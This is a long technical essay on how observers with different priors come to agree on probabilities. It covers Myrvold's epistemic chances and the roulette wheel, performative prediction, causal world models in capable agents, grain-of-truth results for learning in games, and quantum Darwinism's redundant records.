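The method of arbitrary functions, which Johannes von Kries and Henri Poincaré developed in the late nineteenth century, shows how a deterministic device can produce stable probabilities. Myrvold (2012), in *Probabilities in Statistical Mechanics*, analyses a frictionless wheel. Suppose it has 36 equal sectors, alternately red and black, and a fixed pointer indicates a sector ten seconds after someone spins the wheel. Each sector is 10° wide, so increasing the initial speed by 1° per second shifts the result by one sector. The speeds that give red therefore form bands 1° per second wide, alternating with equal bands for black.

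An observer's opinion about the initial speed is a density, a curve whose area over any range of speeds is the probability of that range. Let w be the width of a band and let s be the steepest slope of the curve. Compare a red band with the black band just above it. Between any speed in the red band and the speed w higher, the curve changes by at most sw. Since each band is w wide, the probabilities of the two bands differ by at most sw². If the observer thinks that the speed lies somewhere in a range of length R, there are about R/2w such pairs, so the total probabilities of red and black differ by at most swR/2. The two totals add up to 1, which gives

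|P(red) − ½| ≤ swR/4.

Suppose Carol's density rises in a straight line from zero at 200° per second to a peak at 250, then falls in a straight line to zero at 300. The peak must be 0.02 for the area to be 1, so the slope is 0.0004 and the error is at most 0.01. Halving the width of the sectors halves this limit, and so does letting the wheel turn for twice as long. If Carol's density covers half the range, its slope is four times as steep and the limit doubles.

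Myrvold gives a version that also covers curves with sudden jumps. It uses the total variation V, which is the sum of all the curve's rises and falls. For n sectors and a time t, with speeds in radians per second, the error is at most πV/(2nt), or wV/4.

Alice thinks that every speed between 200° and 300° per second is equally likely. Her probability density rises by 0.01 and falls by 0.01, so she must give red a probability within 0.005 of one half. Bob's opinion is a bell curve centred on 400° per second with a standard deviation of 20, so his probability for red must be within 0.01 of one half. They disagree almost completely about the speed and have seen no evidence in common, yet they nearly agree about the colour.

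The method fails for Dan, who believes that a machine spins the wheel and produces only speeds in the red bands. He spreads his probability evenly over the 50 red bands between 200° and 300° per second, so he is certain of red. His hiker climbs and descends 0.02 fifty times, so V is 2 and the permitted error is 0.5, exactly how far his probability of red, 1, is from one half.

In *Bigger than Chaos* (2003), Michael Strevens generalised the relevant feature of the wheel and called it microconstancy. A device is microconstant if the same proportion of starting conditions in every small range leads to a given result. If the wheel's red sectors are twice as wide as its black ones, that proportion is two thirds for red, and anyone whose probabilities for the speed vary smoothly will give red a probability near two thirds.

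The paint is then a latent, and the method doesn't supply a prior for it. Suppose the dealer has hidden a wheel behind a screen, and it is either two-thirds red or one-third red. Alice thinks the two equally likely, so she gives red a probability of 0.5. Bob is 80% sure it is the redder wheel, so he gives red a probability of 0.6. They agree on the probability of each colour given the latent, but they have to learn about the latent itself from evidence.

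### Myrvold's third kind of probability

In *Beyond Chance and Credence*, Myrvold (2021) argues that the probability of one half for red combines a fact about the wheel with a fact about opinions. He calls this kind of probability an epistemic chance. His earlier paper's definition starts with all the opinions about the initial state that a reasonable person could have, given the information available. Under the actual laws of motion, each opinion gives probabilities for later results, and the definition considers only results that people can feasibly measure. If all the opinions give a result the same probability, within some chosen tolerance, that probability is the result's epistemic chance.

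The definition refers to the actual laws, known or not, so an epistemic chance can be unknown to everyone. People can learn it from repeated trials, as they would learn an objective chance. Myrvold imagines an oracle that knows the laws and can do any calculation but doesn't know the state of the system. By an analogue of the Principal Principle, your credence in a result should be λ, on the supposition that the oracle would recommend a probability of λ.

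Myrvold applies the idea to a gas, Wentworth and Lorell's standard example of a system with a natural latent. Suppose Alice, Bob and Carol have very different opinions about what state a box of gas was in an hour ago. He hypothesizes that once a gas has settled into equilibrium, no feasible measurement will reveal anything about its past. If so, all three can use the standard equilibrium distribution to predict their measurements. Myrvold considers this plausible for real gases, but rigorous theorems are much harder to prove for them than for the wheel.

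Alice and Bob's full opinions about the molecules never converge. *Objective Credences, Epistemic Chances, and Explanations of Time Asymmetry* (Robertson and Franklin, 2024), a review of Myrvold's book, explains that reversible dynamics cannot bring an opinion closer to equilibrium in total variation distance. The same argument applies to any two opinions. Alice and Bob will always disagree on some question about the molecules as much as they disagreed at the start, though it may be a question that no instrument could answer.

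David Albert and Barry Loewer proposed something much closer to a true generative distribution. They start with a uniform probability distribution over all the microscopic states the universe could have had at its low-entropy beginning. Together with the laws of physics, this gives a probability to every event in history. Myrvold objects that the uniform distribution, if applied to the present state of the world alone, would imply that a faded photograph on your desk probably formed by accident from something like a pile of dust. Albert and Loewer need a special assumption about the beginning of the universe to avoid this. It is also hard to call their distribution the true one. If mixing works as Myrvold supposes, many other smooth distributions over the initial states would lead to almost the same predictions, so no feasible measurement could single theirs out.

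### Filan's question about a deterministic world

On AXRP, Filan asked Wentworth how anything could be uncertain in a deterministic universe. Wentworth first answered that many states of a billiard table look the same to an observer. Filan objected that in a chaotic system, a tiny difference at the start makes a large difference later, so the balls should be excellent records of their own initial state. Filan also accepts the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, on which two different states never evolve into the same one. He therefore asked where the information goes.

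Wentworth replied that the loss occurs between the table and the observer, because the observer takes in only a small part of the table's state. He illustrated chaos with a number written in binary. The first ten digits at one step depend on the first eleven digits at the step before, and on the first twelve at the step before that. After a hundred steps, they depend on about a hundred of the original digits, which is too many for ten digits to record. Filan then asked whether the universe's low-entropy beginning might make its state simple enough for an observer to encode. They moved on without settling the question.

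On this account, observers with different instruments can have different distributions at first, but nearly the same one after enough collisions. Wentworth estimated that the uncertainty roughly doubles with every collision. Suppose the table is about a metre across, and that Alice can measure a ball's position to a tenth of a millimetre and Bob to a nanometre. Alice loses track of the balls after about 13 collisions. Bob's instrument is 100,000 times as precise, so he can track them for about 17 more. During those 17 collisions Bob can make predictions that Alice cannot, and their distributions are very different. After about 30 collisions, both have nearly the same spread-out distribution.

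Each observer therefore starts with a separate distribution, and chaos makes their distributions more alike. This favours natural abstraction, which is mainly about what remains predictable far away. But the balls in Wentworth's example lose no energy when they collide, so if Alice and Bob disagree about the total energy on the table, collisions will never settle it. Chaos makes observers agree about the details given the conserved quantities, but the telephone theorem identifies those quantities as the abstractions, and observers still have to measure them.

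### From chances to what an observer sees

Lewis's chances apply to propositions about what happens in the world, but an observer needs probabilities for what it will see. The two can differ if the observer doesn't know who or where it is. Lewis noted this complication and set it aside.

Suppose a dealer tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, he creates one observer, who wakes up alone in a plain room. If it lands tails, he creates 99, each alone in an identical room. One of these observers wakes up knowing the rules but not the result. Some philosophers would say her credence in tails should be 50%, because that was the chance of tails and she knew someone would wake up either way. Others would say 99%, because tails produces 99 times as many observers in her position. Both sides agree on the chances, but the chances don't determine her credence without a further rule for turning them into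 an observer's credences.

Defenders can answer that such cases are rare, because an observer usually knows which instrument it is reading. "The thermometer in this box reads 20 degrees at noon" is a proposition about the world that anyone can consider, and Wentworth and Lorell's premise requires agreement only about particular observables like this one. This answer works for coins and gases, but not where the number of observers depends on the outcome.

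### Who chooses the level of detail?

In *Chance and Context*, Handfield and Wilson allow for chances in a deterministic world by making every chance relative to a body of evidence. More detailed evidence gives a different chance function, which takes precedence over those based on less detailed evidence. On the billiard table, Bob's probabilities would override Alice's. Probabilities based on a complete description of the table would override both, and under deterministic laws they would all be 0 or 1. The objector can then ask why any one of these chance functions should count as the distribution that all minds share.

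In 1961, the mathematicians Edward Thorp and Claude Shannon went to Las Vegas to test a wearable computer that timed a roulette wheel and its ball and predicted roughly where the ball would stop. These predictions gave them reason to assign different probabilities from the ones that suited the other players.

Robertson and Franklin consider the related complaint that physicists ignore fine details only because humans can't track them. They reply that the exact limits of human measurement matter very little to the argument, since the ignored details make almost no difference to any large-scale quantity. The frictionless wheel partly supports them. Its motion washes out differences of opinion about the colour but not about the speed, and no choice of description could change that. So the physics does much to determine where observers will agree. But it doesn't determine how precise their instruments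 are, and a theory about all minds has to cover both the ordinary gambler and the one with the computer.

### Smoothness as a condition on priors

Dan's opinion about the wheel was coherent, so the method needs a reason to exclude it. de Canson (2022), in *Objectivity and the Method of Arbitrary Functions*, argues that the dynamics cannot provide one. The theorem concerns only the probability that the initial speed is one of those that lead to red. If the probabilities of the speeds are somebody's opinions, the result is an opinion too, so any objectivity must already be present before the wheel begins to turn.

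Smoothness also depends on the scale. Someone could relabel the speeds so that every red band takes up nine times as much of the scale as the black band next to it. An opinion spread evenly over the new scale would be smooth on that scale but would give red a probability of 0.9.

One defence is to accept that the priors matter and restrict them. Gallow, in *A Subjectivist's Guide to Deterministic Chance*, builds chances from reasonable initial credences and the dynamics. Myrvold likewise requires only that reasonable opinions be smooth enough for the wheel. Dan's opinion would be reasonable if he had inspected the machine, but it would be strange if he knew only that a person would spin the wheel by hand, since few people could control the speed to within 1° per second. The defence is persuasive for wheels, but it relies on a standard of reasonableness that de Finetti would have called another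 opinion.

Strevens tries to do without opinions by looking at the speeds at which people actually spin wheels. If the frequencies of those speeds vary smoothly, red will come up about half the time, whatever anyone believes. Robertson and Franklin report that Myrvold compares such projects to getting "soup from a stone". But Strevens's answer may be more useful for natural abstraction, because it explains why observers with different priors would find similar frequencies. De Finetti could accept this explanation, since the speeds of past spins are facts. He could still deny that the next spin has a true probability of landing on red.

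## Observers who act on what they see, from 1993

Strevens's explanation relies on the speeds at which people actually spin wheels. A player with an unusually steady hand could make the same wheel land on red nine times in ten, and would be right to expect red on the next spin, while other players should expect red only about half the time. Their correct expectations differ because they spin differently, and more spins would not remove the difference.

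*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) separates an agent's policy from its environment. The policy, π, gives the probability of each action after every possible history. The environment, ν, gives the probability of each observation after every history and action. Both are needed to determine a distribution over histories, written ν^π. Two agents with different policies therefore draw their data from different distributions, even in the same environment.

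Suppose a casino's left slot machine pays out on 60% of plays and its right one on 20%. Alice always plays the left machine and Bob always plays the right. As they keep playing, her win rate approaches 60% and his approaches 20%. The Blackwell–Dubins theorem doesn't apply because they have no common evidence. Alice and Bob can resolve this case by comparing notes and describing the two machines separately. Cases where an action changes what both of them are trying to predict are harder to resolve.

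### Forecasts that change what they forecast

In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) studied predictions that influence their own outcomes. A bank that expects a customer to default may charge a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. They write θ for the parameters of a predictive model and D(θ) for the distribution of data that results when people act on that model. Ordinary machine learning assumes that D(θ) is the same for every θ.

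A model is performatively stable if it is the best model for the data it brings about. If ℓ is the loss, a measure of how bad a prediction turned out to be, then a stable θ* satisfies

θ* = argmin_θ E_{Z∼D(θ*)} ℓ(Z; θ).

Suppose a town's only bakery sometimes runs out of bread on Saturdays, and Alice and Bob publish forecasts of the probability of a shortage in alternate weeks. Readers who expect a shortage buy early, which makes one more likely. Alice has many readers, so when she forecasts q, the bakery runs out with probability 0.2 + 0.5q. Bob has few, so when he forecasts q, the probability is 0.2 + 0.1q. Each keeps the same forecast for a long round of weeks, then replaces it with the frequency of shortages in that round.

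| Rounds completed | Alice's forecast | Bob's forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.800 | 0.800 |
| 1 | 0.600 | 0.280 |
| 2 | 0.500 | 0.228 |
| 3 | 0.450 | 0.223 |
| 10 | 0.400 | 0.222 |

Alice and Bob began in complete agreement, but the evidence led them to different stable forecasts. Alice's solves q = 0.2 + 0.5q, so it is 0.40. Bob's solves q = 0.2 + 0.1q, so it is about 0.22. Both are calibrated, since shortages occur in 40% of the weeks when she says 40% and in 22% of the weeks when he says 22%.

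Perdomo and colleagues proved that this kind of retraining converges to a single stable point if ε < γ/β. Here ε is the most that the distribution of data can move for each unit of change in the model, γ measures how sharply the loss curves upwards around the best model, and β limits how fast the slope of the loss can change. Retraining converges because each round multiplies the distance between any two models by at most εβ/γ, which is less than 1 under this condition. For squared error, β and γ are both 2, so the condition is ε < 1. Alice's ε is 0.5 and Bob's is 0.1, and each round multiplies their distances from their stable forecasts by exactly these factors.

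A stable forecast need not be the most accurate one. Alice's average squared error is 0.2 + 0.1q, so she would minimize it by announcing 0 every week. Readers would be calmer and shortages rarer, though shortages would still happen 20% of the time, and her error would fall from 0.24 to 0.20. Another forecaster with the same readers, who cared about accuracy rather than calibration, could settle on 0 while Alice stayed at 0.40. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a survey of this research, also warns that retraining may end at a stable point far from the best one.

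Two forecasters with the same readers and the same method can still settle on different forecasts. Suppose readers panic when the forecast is 50% or higher. The bakery runs out 90% of the time when they panic and 10% of the time when they don't. Forecasts of 10% and 90% are both stable, and which one a forecaster reaches depends on where they start. The theorem doesn't apply, because the jump at 50% makes the data infinitely sensitive to the forecast.

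A self-defeating forecast may have no stable value, meaning one that equals the probability it produces. In an example from Perdomo and colleagues, an event is certain not to happen if the forecast is at least one half, and certain to happen otherwise. A forecaster who retrains on the results will alternate between 1 and 0 forever. A stable value can be missing only if people's behaviour changes abruptly at some forecast, because a probability that varies continuously with the forecast must equal the forecast somewhere. Even when a stable value exists, retraining may not reach it. If the probability of the event is 1 − q, where q is the forecast, the stable value is 0.5, but a forecaster who starts at 0.3 will alternate between 0.3 and 0.7. The survey describes slowing the retraining to prevent large jumps. If this forecaster moved only halfway each time, they would reach 0.5 in one step.

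### Sharing the response function

A defender of natural abstraction can reply that Alice and Bob disagree about how often shortages occur, but can still agree about what would happen after any given forecast. A response function is a rule that gives the probabilities of outcomes for each possible action. If Alice and Bob both know that the probability of a shortage is 0.2 + 0.5q after Alice forecasts q and 0.2 + 0.1q after Bob forecasts q, they have nothing to dispute. For a week in which Alice announces 40%, both will say the probability is 40%.

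On this reply, Agreement on Observables becomes a condition on each action a:

P[X = x | do(a), M^A] = P[X = x | do(a), M^B].

In the theory of causation, do(a) means that someone brings about a by choice instead of finding that it happened. Each action again gives a single distribution over X, so Wentworth and Lorell's theorem can apply to that distribution. The theorem doesn't guarantee that the same latent will work for every action.

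*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) shows why the distinction between choosing and finding matters. One of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog. An expert knows where the prize is and always opens that box. Someone builds a probabilistic model from records of the expert's choices and their results, but the records leave out what the expert knew. An agent using the model to act then picks box 1 at random. It treats its own pick as it would treat the expert's, so it becomes certain that the prize is in box 1, just as it would have become certain of box 2 if it had picked that one.

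The agent should update on what it sees but not on what it does. Let θ be the position of the prize. Given an expert's choice a, the probability of finding the prize is 1. Given the agent's own choice, it is

P(prize | do(a)) = Σ_θ P(θ) P(prize | θ, a) = ½.

Ortega and colleagues also tried both methods on a gambling machine with five arms. The best arm pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The model came from a noisy expert who picked the best arm 60% of the time. In two of three runs of twenty rounds, an agent that took its own choices as evidence settled mainly on a wrong arm. An agent that treated them as interventions tried more arms at first, and by the end of each run it mostly chose the best one.

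To treat an action as an intervention, an agent must know what causes what. The records of the expert would look the same if opening a box created a prize inside it. In that world, the agent would be right to expect a prize in whichever box it picked. Two observers can therefore agree exactly about everything they have watched the expert do and still disagree about what would happen if they opened a box themselves.

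Alice has a similar problem at the bakery. Once she has settled on 0.40, her records fit a response of 0.2 + 0.5q, but they also fit a constant probability of 0.4 that doesn't depend on her forecast. To find out which is right, she could announce 60% for a while and see whether shortages rise to 50%. She got this kind of evidence from her early rounds of retraining, but a forecaster who started at 0.40 would never get it without deliberately publishing a bad forecast.

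### What capable agents have to learn

Some theorems suggest that capable agents must learn how the world responds, whatever their histories. In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) prove that if an agent keeps making good decisions under a large enough set of known changes to its environment, an approximate causal model of the environment can be recovered from those decisions.

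Suppose Alice is paid for correctly guessing whether a lamp is on, and the lamp is on 80% of the time. An experimenter tells her that he will switch it off in a fraction m of the rounds and otherwise leave it alone. The probability that it is on is then 0.8(1 − m), which falls to one half at m = 0.375. If Alice always guesses as well as possible, she will change her guess at exactly that point, and anyone who sees where she changes it can calculate the 0.8. The proof uses many such switching points to recover both the probabilities and the causal links between variables. If the agent's decisions are only nearly optimal, the errors in the recovered probabilities grow in proportion to how far the decisions fall short of optimal, at least while the shortfall is small, and the method may miss weak causal links.

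The theorem requires the agent to cope with changes to every variable in the environment, and it excludes a set of finely tuned cases. It also assumes that the agent's decision doesn't affect the environment, which is true of Alice's guess about the lamp but not of her bakery forecasts. Richens and Everitt expected that the result could be extended. *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026) cites a later paper that, according to its title, extends the result to hold "even under mediation", the case they had set aside.

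Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, do allow actions to change the environment. Their agent pursues goals made up of several steps, such as reaching one state and then another. Suppose that for every goal of up to n steps, it succeeds at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible agent. Then its policy determines an estimate of each transition probability P, the chance that a given action in a given state leads to some other state, with an error of at most

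√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

In the proof, the agent chooses between two incompatible goals, and its first action shows which goal is more achievable. Many such choices narrow down the probability.

If a transition has a probability of one half, an agent that succeeds 90% as often as the best possible agent on goals of up to 101 steps yields an estimate within about 0.075 of the true value. Estimates from two such agents in the same environment therefore differ by at most 0.15, even if the agents were trained very differently. For goals of up to 10,001 steps, the difference is at most 0.015. In experiments with 20 states and 5 actions, Richens and colleagues recovered accurate estimates on average even from agents that failed completely at some goals.

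This theorem is the strongest support for the reply, since it produces agreement without common evidence or a common prior. However, it assumes that the environment is finite, that the agent observes it completely, that every state can be reached from every other, and that the transition probabilities never change. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) addresses the assumption of complete observation. Agents that care only about the next step are an exception. Richens and colleagues prove that such an agent's policy can be optimal while revealing nothing about the probabilities.

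A more basic limitation for natural abstraction is that both theorems start with a list of states or variables and define the agent's tasks in terms of it. They show that capable agents must know how the items on the list behave, but not that different agents would come up with the same list, which a theory of shared concepts has to explain.

### When the environment is also learning

The assumption that transition probabilities never change is hard to keep once the environment contains other learners. Suppose Alice and Bob now publish in the same weeks, and the bakery runs out with probability 0.1 + 0.5a + 0.1b, where a and b are their forecasts. Each time Bob revises his forecast, Alice's response function shifts. Both forecasts still settle on 0.25, because Alice and Bob now see the same Saturdays. But in a competitive game, each player has a reason to avoid being predictable.

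In 1993 Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer, who would later define weak merging, proved an influential result about such games. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025) explain its main condition, the grain of truth, in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*. Each player's prior over the other players' strategies must give positive probability to the strategies those players actually use. If Bayesian players who know the game meet this condition and repeat the game forever, they learn to predict one another. Their play then approaches a Nash equilibrium, in which no player could do better by changing strategy alone.

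Kalai and Lehrer's own example is a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by defecting but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Each player believes that the other will cooperate until some fixed round, or until someone defects, and then defect forever. Whatever probabilities a player gives to the different rounds, the best reply is another strategy of the same kind, so each player's beliefs include the strategy the other actually uses. Leike and colleagues point out that if the players also consider tit for tat, which copies the opponent's last move, the best reply may no longer be among the strategies they consider.

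When the condition holds, the players come to share a distribution over how the game will go, even though each helps to produce it. But they may never agree about the response function. If Alice and Bob cooperate forever, neither finds out what the other would do after a defection. Alice may believe that Bob would forgive her after three rounds, when he never would. This reverses the bakery case, where they could agree about the response function but not about the frequency of shortages.

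### Why a grain of truth is hard to find

John Nachbar showed in 1997 that, for a large class of games, no set of strategies can meet four apparently reasonable requirements at once. As Wyeth and colleagues summarise them, players must be able to learn to predict any strategy in the set, and the set must stay the same under simple changes such as swapping the names of the actions. Each player must always have a nearly best reply within the set. Finally, under a requirement called purity, for every randomised strategy in the set, the set must also contain a deterministic one that only takes actions to which the randomised strategy gives more than some minimum probability.

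Matching pennies shows where the difficulty comes from. Alice and Bob each show one side of a coin. Alice wins if the sides match, and Bob wins if they differ. If Alice follows a fixed rule that Bob can learn, he will eventually predict her every move and win every round, so her rule was a poor choice. If he can't learn her rule, his prior didn't include it.

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) explains why adding the missing strategy to Bob's prior does not solve the problem. Bob's new beliefs change his best reply, which may not be among the strategies that Alice considers. If she adds it, her own best reply changes, and Bob's prior may not include the new one. The only solution is a set of strategies that already contains the best replies to beliefs about that set.

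In 2016, Leike and colleagues constructed such a set using a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that answers whether a program has more than a given probability of outputting 1, even if that program consults the oracle itself. The oracle avoids paradox because it may answer at random when the true probability exactly equals the number in the question. Suppose a program asks the oracle whether its own output is more likely to be 1 or 0, then outputs the less likely number. Either fixed answer would be false, but if the oracle flips a fair coin, the program outputs 1 half the time and the answer is consistent.

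This solution does not work for a self-defeating forecast, because people react to the exact number the forecaster announces, whereas the program receives only a random yes or no.

Leike and colleagues' set contains every strategy that a program can compute with access to the oracle. It includes all computable strategies and the best replies to a wide range of priors over the set. Nachbar's result does not apply because the set violates the purity condition. One randomised strategy in the set consults the oracle at step t and does the opposite of what the t-th program on a list would do. Every deterministic strategy in the set is on that list, so each must at some step take an action that the randomised strategy never takes.

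Foster and Young (2001) had a different objection. In matching pennies, a rational player randomises only if heads and tails have exactly equal value. A tiny random change to the payoffs would almost certainly break the tie, and then the players would either become predictable or fail to learn. Wyeth and colleagues answer that their set allows only countably many games, which excludes arbitrary real-valued changes, and that the oracle's answers influence the players' beliefs enough to produce exact ties. This answer is valid within their construction, but it requires a precision that no physical player could have.

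The 2016 paper concentrated on players who don't know what game they are in. A grain of truth is not enough for them. In one of the paper's examples, the first player in a game of matching pennies repeats heads, heads, tails, while the second always shows heads. The second wins only a third of the time and could win every round by learning the pattern. But each player's prior gives a high probability to permanent disaster if they ever depart from their routine, so neither experiments. Leike and colleagues avoid this with Thompson sampling, in which an agent picks a hypothesis at random according to its current probabilities and acts for a while as if it were true. This occasionally leads the players to try actions they would otherwise avoid, and they approach an equilibrium. Wyeth and colleagues later gave a full proof for the known, repeated games that Kalai and Lehrer had studied.

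No program can compute a reflective oracle exactly, but a program can approximate some of them with a series of guesses that eventually settle down, though the program cannot determine how close they are. The more serious difficulty is that all the players must use the same oracle. There are many reflective oracles, and they can give different answers about programs that never finish. Wyeth and colleagues admit that assuming a shared oracle is hard to justify, though they suggest it might be reasonable for members of a common culture. This concession is important for the objection because the players, who no longer need a common prior over strategies, still need a common way of settling questions that evidence cannot settle, and two minds that have never met have no obvious reason to share that either.

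### Agents that predict themselves

Meulemans and colleagues build embedding into their theory by having each agent form beliefs about whole universes that include the agent itself. The agent predicts its own actions along with its observations, and treats each action as evidence about which universe it is in.

Suppose Alice and Bob play the prisoner's dilemma once. Each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and a lone cooperator gets 0. Alice knows that Bob runs nearly the same program as she does, so she expects his choice to match hers 90% of the time. If she counts her own choice as evidence, cooperating has an expected value of 2.7 and defecting 1.4. If she treats it as an intervention, as Ortega and colleagues recommend, she holds Bob's chance of cooperating fixed, and defecting is better whatever that chance is. So two agents with the same joint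 distribution over both players' moves can use different response functions.

The two approaches conflict less than they seem to. The agent with the boxes went wrong because it used a model of the expert as a model of itself. With an accurate model of itself, it would have known that its random pick had no connection with the prize, and taking the pick as evidence would have been harmless. The choices of two similar programs are correlated, even though neither causes the other. Decision theorists have long disagreed about whether that correlation should affect what Alice does, and better evidence about Bob would not resolve the dispute.

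Meulemans and colleagues prove that if these agents have a grain of truth, the agents' predictions converge to the true distribution for the universe they are in. The researchers also design a prior over all computable universes that meets this condition. This prior favours simple universes, and a universe with similar agents has a shorter description than one with unrelated agents. An agent with this prior therefore always starts by treating its own behaviour as some evidence about others.

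The response function therefore depends on who is acting. "If I cooperate, Bob probably will too" is true for Alice, but it would be false for Carol if her program had nothing in common with Bob's. The agents could still share a larger function with a separate entry for each agent and action, like the one for the two forecasters at the bakery. Each agent can test only the entries for its own actions. For the rest, it has to rely on watching the others or on its prior.

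## Agreement through redundant records, from 2000

Some facts leave so many records that observers can learn them without sharing a prior or any evidence. If a thousand people photograph a tree, each camera catches different photons, yet every photograph shows the tree in the same place. According to this reply, the photographers agree because light carries the same information about the tree in every direction, and they don't need a common distribution.

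In 2000, the physicist Wojciech Zurek made the first formal attempt to define redundant records within quantum mechanics, as Strasberg (2026) recounts in *Redundant Records of the Past*. This work grew into a theory called quantum Darwinism. Agreement between observers is harder to explain in quantum mechanics than in everyday life, because measuring a quantum system directly usually changes its state, so one observer's measurement can change what the next observer finds.

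### Copies in the environment

Ollivier, Poulin and Zurek (2004), in *Objective properties from subjective quantum states*, call a property objective if many observers can access it at once, discover it without prior knowledge, and reach a consensus about it without prior agreement. They argue that this is possible because observers rarely interact with a system directly and instead intercept fragments of its environment, such as light scattered by the system.

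A qubit is the simplest quantum system. It can be in state 0, state 1, or a combination of the two called a superposition. When it interacts with its surroundings, certain states, called pointer states, survive unchanged. Someone who examines only the qubit soon can't distinguish a superposition of pointer states from a qubit in one unknown pointer state. This process is called decoherence. According to quantum Darwinism, the surroundings also carry away copies of the information about the pointer state.

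Touil, Yan and Zurek (2025), in *Consensus About Classical Reality in a Quantum Universe*, analyse a model simple enough to solve by hand. Suppose a qubit starts in an equal superposition of its pointer states and then interacts once with each of 50 environment qubits. The pointer state determines which of two states each environment qubit ends up in, but these two states overlap by one half, so each copy is imperfect. The information between the system S and a fragment F is

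I(S : F) = H(S) + H(F) − H(S, F),

where H is the quantum version of entropy. The model gives these values:

| Environment qubits in the fragment | Information about the system, in bits |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.811 |
| 2 | 0.954 |
| 3 | 0.989 |
| 25 | 1.000 |
| 48 | 1.046 |
| 49 | 1.189 |
| 50 | 2.000 |

The long flat stretch near 1 bit is called the information plateau. A few qubits provide nearly all the information about which pointer state the system is in, and dozens more add almost nothing. The second bit comes from purely quantum correlations, which an observer can't access if even a few of the 50 qubits are missing.

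Ollivier and colleagues measure redundancy by counting how many separate fragments each hold nearly complete information:

R_δ = N / m_δ.

N is the number of subsystems in the environment, and m_δ is the number an observer must measure to learn all but a fraction δ of the available information. In the example, the best measurement on two qubits reveals 88% of the bit and the best measurement on three reveals 96%, so with δ at 10%, m_δ is 3 and the redundancy is about 17. The choice of δ has little effect on the redundancy. Blume-Kohout and Zurek (2006) found in *Quantum Darwinism* that raising δ from 2% to 25% changes the redundancy by less than half.

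Ollivier and colleagues also proved that redundancy singles out one property. In their own model of 50 spins, each property of the system corresponds to a direction. The whole environment contains information about almost any property, but only properties within about 13 degrees of the pointer property leave redundant records. Observers who each hold a small fragment can therefore learn about the pointer state and little else. Touil and colleagues show that if two fragments lack fractions δ and δ′ of the information about the system, and the rest of the environment has fully decohered the system, the fragments share at least 1 − δ − δ′ of that information. In the example, a pair of two-qubit fragments shares 0.91 bits.

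A plateau alone does not guarantee objectivity, because the information may be in a form that no separate observer can read. *Environment Alignment and Redundant Record Formation in Imperfect-CNOT Quantum Darwinism* (2026) describes a stricter standard called spectrum broadcast structure. Each fragment must carry a distinguishable record of the system's value, and the fragments must be independent once that value is known. These two conditions closely correspond to redundancy and mediation, so a pointer state that meets the standard is in effect a natural latent over the fragments.

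### One question for everyone, but not always an answer

Does this depend on a special kind of interaction? Brandão, Piani and Horodecki (2013), in *Generic emergence of classical features in quantum Darwinism*, proved that half of it does not. Take a system with d distinguishable states that starts uncorrelated with n other systems, and let them all interact in any way whatever. Then there is a single measurement such that, for all but a fraction δ of the n fragments, the information reaching the fragment is almost what it would be if someone had made that measurement and sent the fragment a message about the result. The error is at most

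(27 ln(2) d⁶ log d / (nδ³))^(1/3).

For one qubit and 10¹⁵ fragments, the bound is about 0.01 for at least 99% of the fragments. It grows quickly with the size of the system. With ten qubits, d is 1,024 and the same environment gives a bound of about 6,000, which is useless because the error can never exceed 2.

Brandão and colleagues call this result objectivity of observables. Observers can use the fragments to answer only one question about the system, and it is the same question for nearly all fragments. Objectivity of outcomes, which also requires that the fragments contain the answer, can fail. If the interaction is chosen completely at random, a fragment smaller than half the environment typically contains almost no information about the system. Agreement therefore depends on the particular interactions found in nature. When each observer can find the answer separately, they will probably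 agree on it, but if each fails to identify it once in 100 million tries, the proof guarantees only that two observers agree at least 88% of the time.

Experiments have confirmed the mechanism on a small scale. Groups working with photons and with defects in diamond reported the first signs of it in 2018 and 2019. Zhu, Salice and colleagues (2025), in *Observation of Quantum Darwinism and the Origin of Classicality with Superconducting Circuits*, considered those results limited because they relied on special initial states or very small environments. Their first experiment used 12 superconducting qubits. Two entangled qubits formed the system, and the other ten stood in for photons in the environment, each interacting with the system through a randomly chosen operation. As the researchers increased the environment from two qubits to ten, the states of the system clustered more tightly around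 its two pointer states. An observer could tell which pointer state the system was in by checking whether a fragment of the environment contained more zeros or more ones.

In a second experiment with nine qubits, one qubit was the system, four recorded it, and four disturbed the records. At the setting with no disturbance, a single recording qubit held about 1 bit of information about the system. A second or third added almost nothing, but all four together held 1.83 bits, close to the theoretical value of 2.

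Zhu and colleagues built their circuits to produce redundant records, so the experiments don't show how common such records are in nature. Strasberg argues that few natural systems have the finely tuned interactions the standard models require. He also objects that those models compare the environment with the system's present state, while most records, such as dinosaur bones, are about the past. When he redefines redundancy to cover past events, it appears in more models, including some whose environments settle towards equilibrium.

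Scattered light is the favourite example, but Strasberg points out that the standard calculations concern objects smaller than a virus, and that the information is in tiny shifts in the light's phase, which human eyes can't detect. He concludes that redundancy is necessary for objectivity but not sufficient. Observers also need instruments that can read the records, and different kinds of mind may have different instruments.

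### The division into system and fragments

All these results begin with a world already divided into a system and fragments. Fields (2011), in *On the Ollivier-Poulin-Zurek definition of objectivity*, argues that this makes the definition of objectivity circular. The definition requires observers to reach a consensus without prior agreement, but they must agree on which system they are observing before they can compare results. The laws of physics, he argues, don't favour one way of dividing the universe over another, so the observers must supply the division themselves.

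In *Comment on "Quantum Darwinism, Decoherence, and the Randomness of Quantum Jumps"* (2014), Kastner similarly objects that physicists choose the parts according to what a human observer could identify and measure, and so assume the everyday world they set out to explain. Zurek's review *Quantum Darwinism* (2009) gives her some support, since it requires only that someone can measure each subsystem individually.

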